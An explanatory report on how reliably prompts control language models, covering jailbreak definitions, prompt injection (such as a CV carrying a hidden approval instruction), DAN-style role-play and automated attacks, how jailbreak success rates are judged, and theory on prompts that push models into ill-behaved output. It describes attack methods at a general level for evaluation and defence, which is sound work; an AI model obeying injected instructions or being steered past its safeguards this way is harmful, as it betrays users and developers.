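# How reliably prompts control language models: jailbreak transfer, prompt sensitivity and the limits of instructions

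## What a jailbreak is and what it means for a prompt to be reliable

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to get a response. Developers use prompts to tell their models, in ordinary language, what to do, what tone to take and which subjects to avoid. Some users write prompts to get help that the developer has tried to make the model withhold, and an input that gets such help is called a jailbreak. Both groups rely on their wording to have a particular effect, but that effect may not appear on a second try, with a different question, after a small rephrasing, on another company's model, or a month later.

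### How a prompt becomes a response

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one may take several. The model processes the whole sequence and scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the response.

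The draw is usually random, and a setting called temperature controls how random. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model is explaining a fault in a program and only two tokens can come next, "bug" and "gremlin", with "bug" scoring 2 points higher. The model produces "gremlin" about 12% of the time at a temperature of 1, 2% at 0.5 and 27% at 2. In the limit as the temperature approaches zero, it always produces the top-scoring token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

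A prompt can normally produce a range of responses, and that range also depends on the system and its settings. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the response as R = L(P; φ), where L is the system, P is the prompt and φ is the settings, including the temperature and the system prompt. A claim that a prompt "works" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the settings.

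The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the developer, or from an operator (a business that builds a product on the developer's model). Chat software places it before the user's first message and inserts markers between the parts, but the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. An unusual but harmless example dates from April 2026, when the system prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, included a line forbidding any talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Willison (2026) reproduces the wording in full, and Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* traced it to a file that OpenAI had itself posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

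OpenAI needed the line because of an accident in training. A developer first trains a model to predict the next token in a vast body of writing, then trains it on sample responses and by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a scoring system grades the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more probable. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company had been training an optional "Nerdy" personality, and its scoring favoured creature metaphors. In 76.2% of the datasets in OpenAI's audit, responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins tended to outscore responses to the same problem that did not. OpenAI applied this scoring only under the Nerdy system prompt, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

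Safety training uses the same tools. The developer rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones, often on the basis of human ratings. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* points out that these ratings vary from rater to rater and contain errors. The model learns a tendency to refuse, but nobody deliberately chose the exact limits of that tendency. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts hand-made jailbreaks by the two weaknesses they exploit. Some put a request into a form that the model can process but that its safety training hardly covered. Others exploit the conflict between the model's trained habits of following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

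Developers therefore also put filters around the model. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, distinguishes screening the prompt before the model processes it, training the model itself, and adding system-level guards that check and monitor the running product. Together, these are the model's safeguards.

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compares asking a model to avoid certain words with blocking those words during generation. Two models played Taboo in Italian on 194 cards, describing a word without using a list of forbidden ones. With the ban in the prompt, the small model Gemma 3 4B produced a valid description 91.2% of the time. When the researchers blocked the forbidden words by setting the probability of the matching tokens to zero, the figure rose to 98.5%. But the blocking could be too broad. One card's forbidden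 phrase contained the Italian words for "for" and "the", so its block list grew to 2,171 tokens, including ordinary prepositions. And with gpt-oss-20b, a larger model that writes out its reasoning first, blocking did worse than asking (92.3% against 97.4%). In nearly all the remaining failures under blocking, the model gave away the answer itself, which was not on the block list.

### Jailbreaks, injections and some neighbouring terms

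A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to withhold. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Studies set their own thresholds for "most" and judge success in their own ways. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. A prompt transfers when it works on a model or request it wasn't made for. When a jailbreak found on one model is tried on another, the first is the source model and the second is the target model.

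Elicitation is the broadest of these terms. It covers any attempt to bring out a behaviour, ability or piece of knowledge that a model does not show by default. A user who coaxes Codex into reciting its system prompt is eliciting something, and so is a researcher who tries different phrasings to find out whether a model can solve a hard problem. Jailbreaking is the kind of elicitation that tries to get past a model's safeguards.

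People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whereas in a prompt injection, as this report uses the term, the attacker is a third party whose text reaches the model through a web page, an email or a file, and the user is often the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications and a candidate who hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. In Codex, a programmer who persuades the agent to write a goblin story has got round an instruction, though this isn't strictly a jailbreak because the goblin ban doesn't protect anyone. If the agent writes about goblins because a stranger left a comment telling it to in a code file it opened, the stranger has injected a prompt.

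Willison named prompt injection in 2022 and later distinguished it from jailbreaking in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024). Willison uses the term only for attacks that exploit the way an application appends untrusted text from someone else to a trusted prompt written by its developer. Usage still varies. NIST counts a user's attempt to override the system prompt as "direct" prompt injection and calls the third-party kind "indirect". A writer at Learn Prompting, a site that teaches prompt writing, admitted in an explainer to having misunderstood how prompt injection and jailbreaking relate until an online exchange with Willison and others.

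The mix-up is understandable, because both attacks exploit the fact that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Telephone networks once had a similar weakness. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recalls that control signals travelled on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the exchange. In the 1980s, a new standard fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. In a language model, as David C puts it, there is only ever a next token, and developers have to try to add any boundary between instructions and data on top.

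OpenAI trains its models on what it calls a chain of command, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents as a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. Such a ranking is generally called an instruction hierarchy, in which developer and operator instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank text from documents or tools. But models learn this ranking through training. Research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, summarised by Willison (2026), found that models identify whose text a passage is partly by its style, and not only by the markers around it.

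Evidence about jailbreaks belongs with evidence about ordinary instructions because both are attempts to control a model by changing the text it conditions on. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the text before it. An operator who adds a line about goblins changes that earlier text to try to make some continuations less likely, while a jailbreaker changes it to try to make others more likely. Only training makes one piece of text count for more than another. The operator and the jailbreaker also differ in how much success they need.

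### From role-play prompts to layered safeguards

The jailbreaks that circulated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 were short, hand-written pieces of prose. Corin (2023), in *LLM Prompt Injection*, recalled that the first successful ones were straightforward, and guessed that OpenAI was patching them by changing ChatGPT's own prompt and filtering its output with ordinary software. Many used role-play, in which the user assigns the model a character without restrictions. The best known was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Researchers then automated the process, first with programs that search for effective strings and later with models that write and refine jailbreaks for other models. By March 2025, NIST was listing these methods alongside attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation. Developers responded by adding layers of safeguards. A November 2025 update to the *International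 AI Safety Report* described a "defence-in-depth" strategy that combines safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that one failure does not defeat the whole system. For models that act as agents, *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks of such systems, extends these layers to planning, tool use and messages to other agents.

### Five senses in which a prompt can be reliable

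A prompt's reliability over repeated samples can be measured by its per-attempt success probability, the chance that one sampled response to that fixed prompt shows the behaviour in question. Codex may, for example, follow the goblin line in nineteen of twenty responses to the same request, though OpenAI's account doesn't give the actual probability. Averages can hide the effect of temperature on this probability. On 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the success probabilities of individual prompts became far more varied.

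A jailbreaker who can retry needs only one success, while an operator wants the instruction to hold every time. Help Net Security reports that prompt injection succeeds about 50% of the time when attackers get ten attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would need a chance of just under 7% to produce that figure. For the operator, an instruction that holds in 99% of responses still fails about ten times in a thousand.

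*Over different requests.* A ban on goblins costs nothing when the user wants a sorting function repaired. It is under strain when the user asks for help with the monsters in a fantasy game (and there the Codex line makes its exception for relevance). Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this strain on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model whose weights anyone can download. The test used 2,500 questions with one natural one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and added an instruction not to use that very word. For each question Rana first computed P₀, the probability that the model would give the word with no ban in place, and then drew 16 samples with the ban. The model broke the ban in 5% of samples where P₀ was below 0.2, and in 44% where it was 0.8 or more. A logistic curve fits the trend:

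probability of a violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Individual questions varied widely around this trend. The rates come from one small model and a ban on giving the correct answer, which is about as hard to obey as a ban can be, so they are a poor guide to how often Codex mentions goblins. The trend is more useful because it shows that an instruction is weakest where the model was already most inclined to do what the instruction forbids.

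The Taboo figures also describe reliability over requests. Candussio and colleagues used greedy decoding, with one response per card, so their 91.2% reflects variation between cards and doesn't show how results for a single card would vary over repeated samples. For jailbreaks, the word "universal" refers to reliability over requests.

*Over rewordings.* Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's output when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. For example, if OpenAI had written "keep your metaphors free of creatures" instead of listing animals, the meaning would have been close to the same, but the model might have behaved differently. Rana's results suggest that the list may be the riskier choice. Naming the forbidden word had raised its probability in 27% of the questions where the ban failed, compared with 13% where it held. Rana suggests banning a category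 without naming the word, but did not test this. Attacks can also depend on wording. When Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell removed the telltale style from attack texts but kept the meaning, average success fell from 61% to 10%, a result that Willison (2026) singled out.

A prompt's reliability can vary between models. With the same Taboo instruction, Gemma's descriptions were valid 91.2% of the time, compared with 97.4% for gpt-oss-20b with reasoning switched on and 72.2% with it switched off. Such comparisons need a baseline, because a model that never had the goblin habit would pass any test of the goblin instruction even if the instruction had no effect. Candussio and colleagues measured this baseline by running the game without the ban. Gemma's descriptions were still valid 34.0% of the time, and those of gpt-oss-20b without reasoning 24.7%. Models can differ even more in their vulnerability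 to jailbreaks. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on four leading models and found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A prompt's effect can change over time even if its wording doesn't, because the system around it changes. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 needed a written instruction because it had begun training before anyone found the cause, but a successor trained on the cleaner data and without that reward may not need one. Jailbreaks tend to stop working sooner than other prompts, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well for this reason, so they rebuilt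 the underlying techniques in new wording. They also found that a newer model is not always safer. When experts chose the combinations, they found ten universal jailbreaks in the biological domain for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains.

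## How success is scored, and why published rates disagree

Before Timm and colleagues could count universal jailbreaks, they had to decide when a single response was a success. Every jailbreak study makes that decision somehow, and most then report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested requests for which the attack worked. Suppose a tester has n requests and allows up to K responses to each. If yᵢₜ is the response to request i on attempt t, and the judge J marks it 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

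ASR = (number of requests i with J(yᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one t ≤ K) / n

The judge of whether an attempt succeeded may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. The attack success rate counts requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, so a request that worked once in a hundred attempts adds as much to the rate as one that worked every time. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the name misleading, because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed.

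### One set of responses, three rates

In an invented example, a bakery's chatbot has safeguards meant to keep its recipes secret. A tester tries a jailbreak twice on each of five recipes. Judge A counts any response without a refusal phrase, such as "sorry" or "I can't", as a success. Judge B counts any response that reveals part of the recipe. Judge C counts only a response with a recipe that a baker could follow.

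| Recipe | Attempt | Response | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rye bread | 1 | Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 2 | The question, translated into French | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Croissants | 1 | Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 2 | Ingredients without quantities | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheesecake | 1 | Full recipe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | 2 | Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ginger biscuits | 1 | A short history of ginger | 1 | 0 | 0 |
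| | 2 | "Sorry for the wait", then the full recipe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sourdough | 1 | Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 2 | Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each judge applied its own rule correctly, but the attack success rate is 80% according to judge A, 60% according to B and 40% according to C. If the tester had stopped after one attempt per recipe, the three rates would have been 40%, 20% and 20%.

### When two rates can be compared

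Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on standard care. Doctors treat these figures as estimates of survival in a wider population that includes future patients. If the 65% turned out to be a two-year survival rate, nobody would accept the comparison, however many patients had taken part.

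They conclude that a comparison of two ASRs is meaningful if it meets two requirements. The quantities that the rates estimate must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). To define the quantity, they ask researchers to state a threat model with three parts: the exact criteria for a success, the distribution of harmful requests that matters, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources. In an actual evaluation, the judge stands in for the criteria and a list of sample requests stands in for the distribution.

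In a 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues compared two methods using success rates that were measured differently. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, they reported a rate of 89% for their own method, which varies the model's sampling settings, and 31% for one that searches for effective strings of characters. But they drew 392 responses per request for their own method and judged the most promising one, while the rival method got a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time.

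A fairer baseline is to repeat the plain request as many times as the attack is tried. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues and sent each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, at a high temperature and with no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for the unmodified requests, with one response each, and 88% for the best of their 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 attempts. The two teams used different judges, so comparing 83% with 88% gives only a rough indication. Still, most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60% on that model, so repeating the plain request may work better than those jailbreaks.

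Attacks also have their own settings, and a paper may report only the result from the best ones. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested one published attack in nine configurations on Mistral-7B, a small open model, using 100 requests. The best configuration succeeded on 69% of the requests and the average one on 39.7%, while at least one of the nine succeeded on 88%. The 69% figure describes an attacker who knows the best configuration, and the 88% figure describes one who tries them all. The literature has no settled names for these two measures. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper uses "Top-1" for the share of requests on which any variant works, and another uses it for the rate of the single best variant, so either 88% or 69% could be reported as "Top-1".

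The sample requests can undermine validity too. Many of the 160 requests were meant to break AI companies' usage policies but did not. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests in the "political activities" category, complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for one, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Several asked whether the model *could* do a forbidden thing, without asking it to do it. Yet Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban.

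### Eight attacks, three judges and a change of budget

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge can change the reported success rate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They ran eight attacks on three open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) using 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. This gave 150 combinations of request and model per attack.

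Their first judge was keyword matching, which works like judge A in the bakery. The second was a classifier, a small model trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses. The third was a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, which followed the scoring instructions from StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark. Under those instructions, specific and convincing answers earn credit and refusals earn none. The results for three of the attack families, and the average for all eight, were as follows.

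| Attack family | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Low-resource languages have little written material for a model to learn from. Translating requests into them was the most successful of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the least successful according to the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final Vicuna responses picked by the classifier's selection step and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. For example, when asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, the model clumsily restated the request. Keyword matching counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal phrase.

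The judges have no consistent order from lenient to strict. The classifier counted far more translated requests as successes than Qwen3-30B did, but none of the nested fiction. On Vicuna, persuasion scored 100% with Qwen3-30B but only 92% with keyword matching, presumably because a response can include a stock refusal phrase and still help, as the second answer about ginger biscuits does.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, and Nguyen and colleagues did not check their judges against independent human labels. Qwen3-30B, which ranked persuasion first, had also written the prompts for that attack, so its ranking calls for some caution. The translation result is better supported, because people read many of the responses and saw that they didn't answer the request.

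The number and arrangement of attempts also affected the scores. In the main test on Vicuna, nested fiction got one response per request and scored 32% with the Qwen3 judge, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request could use up to 25 responses and scored 64%. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five responses, the order reversed, with nested fiction rising to 66% and rewriting falling to 16%. Rewriting also had one starting point instead of five, so the smaller budget may not explain its whole drop. They ran the experiment once and claim no statistical significance for the difference.

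All three models are small, and two date from 2023, so these rates don't show how well today's frontier models resist jailbreaks. The experiment tests how scoring affects the success rate, which was 96.0% with one method and 2.7% with another for the same attack and models. The choice of judge mattered even without a jailbreak. When the team sent each plain request to Llama 2 a hundred times, the rate was 100% by keyword matching and 50% by the Qwen3 judge.

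### Checking judges against people

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had built their benchmark because they suspected that published rates were too high. A language model reads the request and the response, decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

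score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 4 for specificity (0.75 after rescaling) and 2 for convincingness (0.25) scores 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues required more than 0.5, so they would have counted it as a failure.

Souly and colleagues compared several automated judges with the median rating of five people on 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, matching refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average. Its ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the attacks it ranked high tended to be ones that people ranked low. StrongREJECT overstated success by 0.01, with a rank correlation of 0.85. HarmBench, a classifier trained for this task, did about as well.

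More recent checks of judges seem to contradict each other. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six common judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. On the first set, which includes refusals, a judge called JADES matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and HarmBench 88.3%. The same team built JADES and the first set, but JADES also came first on the second. JADES divides a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, and Mu found that structured scoring of this kind generally beat a single overall verdict. By contrast, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses and found that four judges, including HarmBench, performed close to chance. On a balanced sample, where guessing would be right half the time, HarmBench's accuracy was 45% for plain requests to one model and 58% for those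 to another.

Much of the gap probably comes from which responses people labelled. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gave its human labellers only responses that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. Its near-chance result therefore applies to hard cases, not to judging in general. But an attack success rate counts the flagged responses, and a judge with high overall accuracy can still be poor at them. Mu's second set contains no refusals, and only 73 of its 330 responses are successes, so a judge that labelled every response a failure would be 78% accurate. The JailbreakBench judge reached 85.5%, but more than a third of the responses it labelled successes were failures according to the human labels.

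Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors when there is one attempt per request. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge passes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Then

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two models (α = 50%), and a judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge counts 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones as successes on the first model, the expected ASR is 60%. If it counts 76% and 16% on the second, the expected ASR is 46%. The first model then looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its responses. A similar effect may explain a case that Chouldechova and colleagues cite from a paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40%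 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

Extra attempts make false positives more likely, since a request counts as a success if the judge errs on any one of its responses. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that mistakes 1% of failures for successes would, over 50 independent attempts per request, score about 39.5% of requests as successes even if the attack never worked. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request had the highest reported ASR. After the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people considered harmful, it had the lowest.

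Human labels depend on a definition too. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* were told to look for willingness to comply, so they could mark instructions as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work. StrongREJECT was designed to measure how useful the answer would be to the person asking.

### Whether the answers are any use

Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate on GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but most of the responses they got were vacuous or incoherent. Attacks of this kind also did poorly in the later test by Nguyen and colleagues. Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make a model less capable as well as more willing to answer, and ran two experiments to separate the effects. They applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests for a model without safety training, which would answer anyway, and to harmless exam questions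 for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, turned this loss into a measurement. It is hard to grade a harmful answer, and harder to know how good it would have been without the safeguards. So they took harmless questions with known answers, in biology and school mathematics, and made models refuse them, either through the system prompt or through further training. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. If B is the accuracy of the original model and U is its accuracy on the questions it answers when jailbroken, then

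jailbreak tax = (B − U) / B

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 45% when jailbroken has a jailbreak tax of 50%. Across eight types of jailbreak, the tax on mathematics ranged from almost nothing to 92%. It had no clear relation to how often an attack got past refusals, so two equally successful attacks could produce answers of very different quality. A simple counter-instruction in the system prompt did not reduce accuracy, which rules out the added refusal training or instructions as the cause of the loss.

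The researchers also tested a commercial model's existing safeguards. They reworded arithmetic problems to mention weapons or other alarming subjects, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. As a control, they used versions about unicorns and other odd but harmless subjects. Some jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26% compared with the control.

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost about as much performance when jailbroken as smaller ones. Newer evidence suggests that larger models lose less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models with five scientific benchmarks. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. At that setting, jailbroken Opus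 still outscored the mid-sized Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on every benchmark.

The choice of attacks may explain part of the difference. The largest capability losses in the earlier study came from attacks in which a second model rewrites the request, whereas none of the 28 jailbreaks needed a model to construct it. Even so, losses were larger on questions that required more reasoning. Across all the Claude models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers who argue that a model is safe to release not to count on jailbreaks making it much less capable.

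### What to ask of a reported rate

Papers on jailbreaks often report results in the form "88% on Vicuna". The 88% could be a share of responses or of requests, and if it is of requests, the figure means little without the number of attempts at each. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the rate for unmodified requests, with the same settings and number of attempts, to show how much the jailbreak added. It also helps to read a few of the requests to see whether answering them would do any harm.

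A reader should ask what the judge counted as a success, and whether anyone compared its verdicts with human labels on responses from this attack and this model. The judge's error rate varies with both, so agreement with human labels elsewhere isn't enough. If the same judge guided the attack, the attack may have been optimized to satisfy the judge without producing anything useful. If several configurations were possible, the paper should report the average success rate as well as the best. If the claim is that a jailbreak makes a model dangerous, the quality of the answers matters as much as their number.

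A difference between two rates is evidence about the attacks or the models only if both rates were measured under the same conditions. Readers often can't tell whether they were. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define their rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. They also found that these problems are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the researchers kept very detailed records.

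## What theory says prompts can and cannot do

An attack success rate describes only the prompts tested. A model that resists every jailbreak in a test may still fail against a new one, and an instruction that works in every trial may fail when a conversation opens in a way nobody tested. Mathematical arguments can cover all possible prompts, provided their assumptions fit real models.

### A model as a mixture of two writers

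In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one ill behaved. If P(s) is the probability that the model assigns to a text s, then

P(s) = α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s)

where P₋ is the ill-behaved part, P₊ is the well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before anyone enters a prompt. Each sentence has a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. The model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it would produce. In this picture, safety training works by making α small.

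A prompt shifts the weights as evidence shifts a belief. Suppose an office worker finds an unsigned note and knows that almost all such notes come from a polite colleague. The first rude sentence might be a bad joke, but after several more the worker will suspect someone else. In the same way, a prompt s changes the weight of the ill-behaved part from α to

w(s) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α) / α) · (P₊(s) / P₋(s)))

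Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has a polite part and a rude part, and every sentence in the prompt is ten times as likely to come from the rude part as from the polite one. The weight of the rude part then grows as follows.

| Sentences in the prompt | α = 1 in 1,000 | α = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 91% | 1% |
| 5 | 99% | 9% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 50% |
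| 8 | 99.999% | 99% |

Making the rude part a thousand times rarer costs the attacker only three more sentences.

The general theorem needs two conditions. The ill-behaved part must have an average score of at most some negative number γ, whatever text comes before. Its text must also be recognisably its own: on average, each sentence it writes must add at least β to the natural logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s). Wolf and colleagues prove that, for any small ε, some prompt then brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and that this prompt needs no more than about

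(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences. In the toy case β is ln 10, or about 2.3. With ε = 0.1 the formula gives 4.6 sentences for the larger α and 7.6 for the smaller one, so five and eight sentences are enough.

An operator can respond with a system prompt that favours the well-behaved part. Three opening sentences that are each ten times as likely to come from the polite part would cancel three rude ones, and the attacker would have to write three more. Under some further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that the length of text that guarantees the attacker's success grows roughly in proportion to the length of the protective prompt, so a long enough attack can overcome any such prompt. When they tried the default protective prompt of Llama 2 13B Chat, it delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence, but a test of one model and one prompt is little evidence of how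 well system prompts work in general.

The same reasoning applies to two other defences. In a conversation, each refusal stays in the text and counts as evidence for the well-behaved part of the model, so an attacker who starts with a weak prompt has to write more in total. A developer can also sample n responses and show only the best behaved, which adds ln(n)/β sentences to the bound. In the toy case, picking the best of 100 adds two sentences.

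### Whether real models fit the assumptions

We can easily write a language model as a mixture of two parts by sorting the many sources of its training text, some ruder than others, into two groups. The stronger assumption is that the ill-behaved part keeps behaving badly however long the text becomes.

Suppose a chatbot makes 1% of its sentences insults, at random, whatever came before. No prompt can raise the chance of an insult above 1%. The theorem doesn't apply to this chatbot because it requires a rude part with a fixed weight, which would produce long runs of insults at least that often. This chatbot's chance of producing an unbroken run of insults shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The paper's abstract describes the result as covering any behaviour with a "finite probability of being exhibited by the model", within the limits of its framework. The framework also requires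 the behaviour to be a lasting tendency that earlier text can strengthen. Without that requirement, the result would cover almost any behaviour, since a model sampled at an ordinary temperature gives almost every text some tiny probability.

Role-play jailbreaks suggest that models do have such tendencies. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested more directly whether prompts act like evidence. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, up to 128 yes-or-no questions with answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist. The probability that the model would answer the next question as that persona rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off, as the weights in the toy table do. Their formula also covers direct changes to the model's internal activations, and its predictions for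 settings not used in fitting it correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

However, each new example added less evidence than the one before, whereas the basic theorem assumes a gain of at least β per sentence. If the total evidence grew with the square root of the number of sentences, the toy attacker would need nine sentences instead of three to reach a weight of 50%, and 36 instead of six for the smaller α. Wolf and colleagues show that their result can be extended to gains that shrink in a similar way, so the prompt would still exist but would be longer. The persona experiments support the idea of a prompt as evidence, but a yes-or-no answer from a small model is very different from detailed help with a harmful request.

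Wolf and colleagues also estimated the quantities in their formula for Llama models, on behaviours such as agreeableness. They put ln(1/α) between 18 and 30, which makes α between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. With β between 5 and 20, even weights this small correspond to prompts of a few sentences, so a limit on prompt length would offer little protection. For Llama 2 13B Chat, they estimated about three sentences, close to the length at which the model's behaviour actually changed.

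β was about five times larger after safety training than before. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. In the toy case, suppose training cut α from one in a thousand to one in a million, but made each sentence of the prompt a hundred times as likely to come from the rude part, up from ten times. The attacker would still need three sentences to reach 50%, so training would not make this attack any harder, though it would make the chatbot far less rude to everyone else.

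Proving that a prompt exists doesn't provide a way to find it. This proof relies on text from the ill-behaved part of the model, and nobody can separate that part from the rest of a real model. The experiments on Llama 2 used a stand-in for it, so they show that finding an effective prompt can be feasible for a model whose weights are public. They don't show how much work an attacker would need to do against a commercial product. Measuring that requires red-team trials, in which people attack a system to test it.

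The theorem also covers only the next sentence. A single insult is a complete failure for a polite chatbot, but instructions for making a weapon require many correct sentences in a row, and the theorem doesn't require the ill-behaved part to know any chemistry. The jailbreak tax that Nikolić and colleagues measured reflects this difference between complying and giving a useful answer.

### Filters outside the model

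Wolf and colleagues analyse the model alone, without the filters that commercial products usually add. Their theorem leaves open whether a filter could stop the attack, because a prompt that brings out the model's ill-behaved part may look suspicious, and the resulting text may look even more so. Other researchers have therefore studied how effective filters can be.

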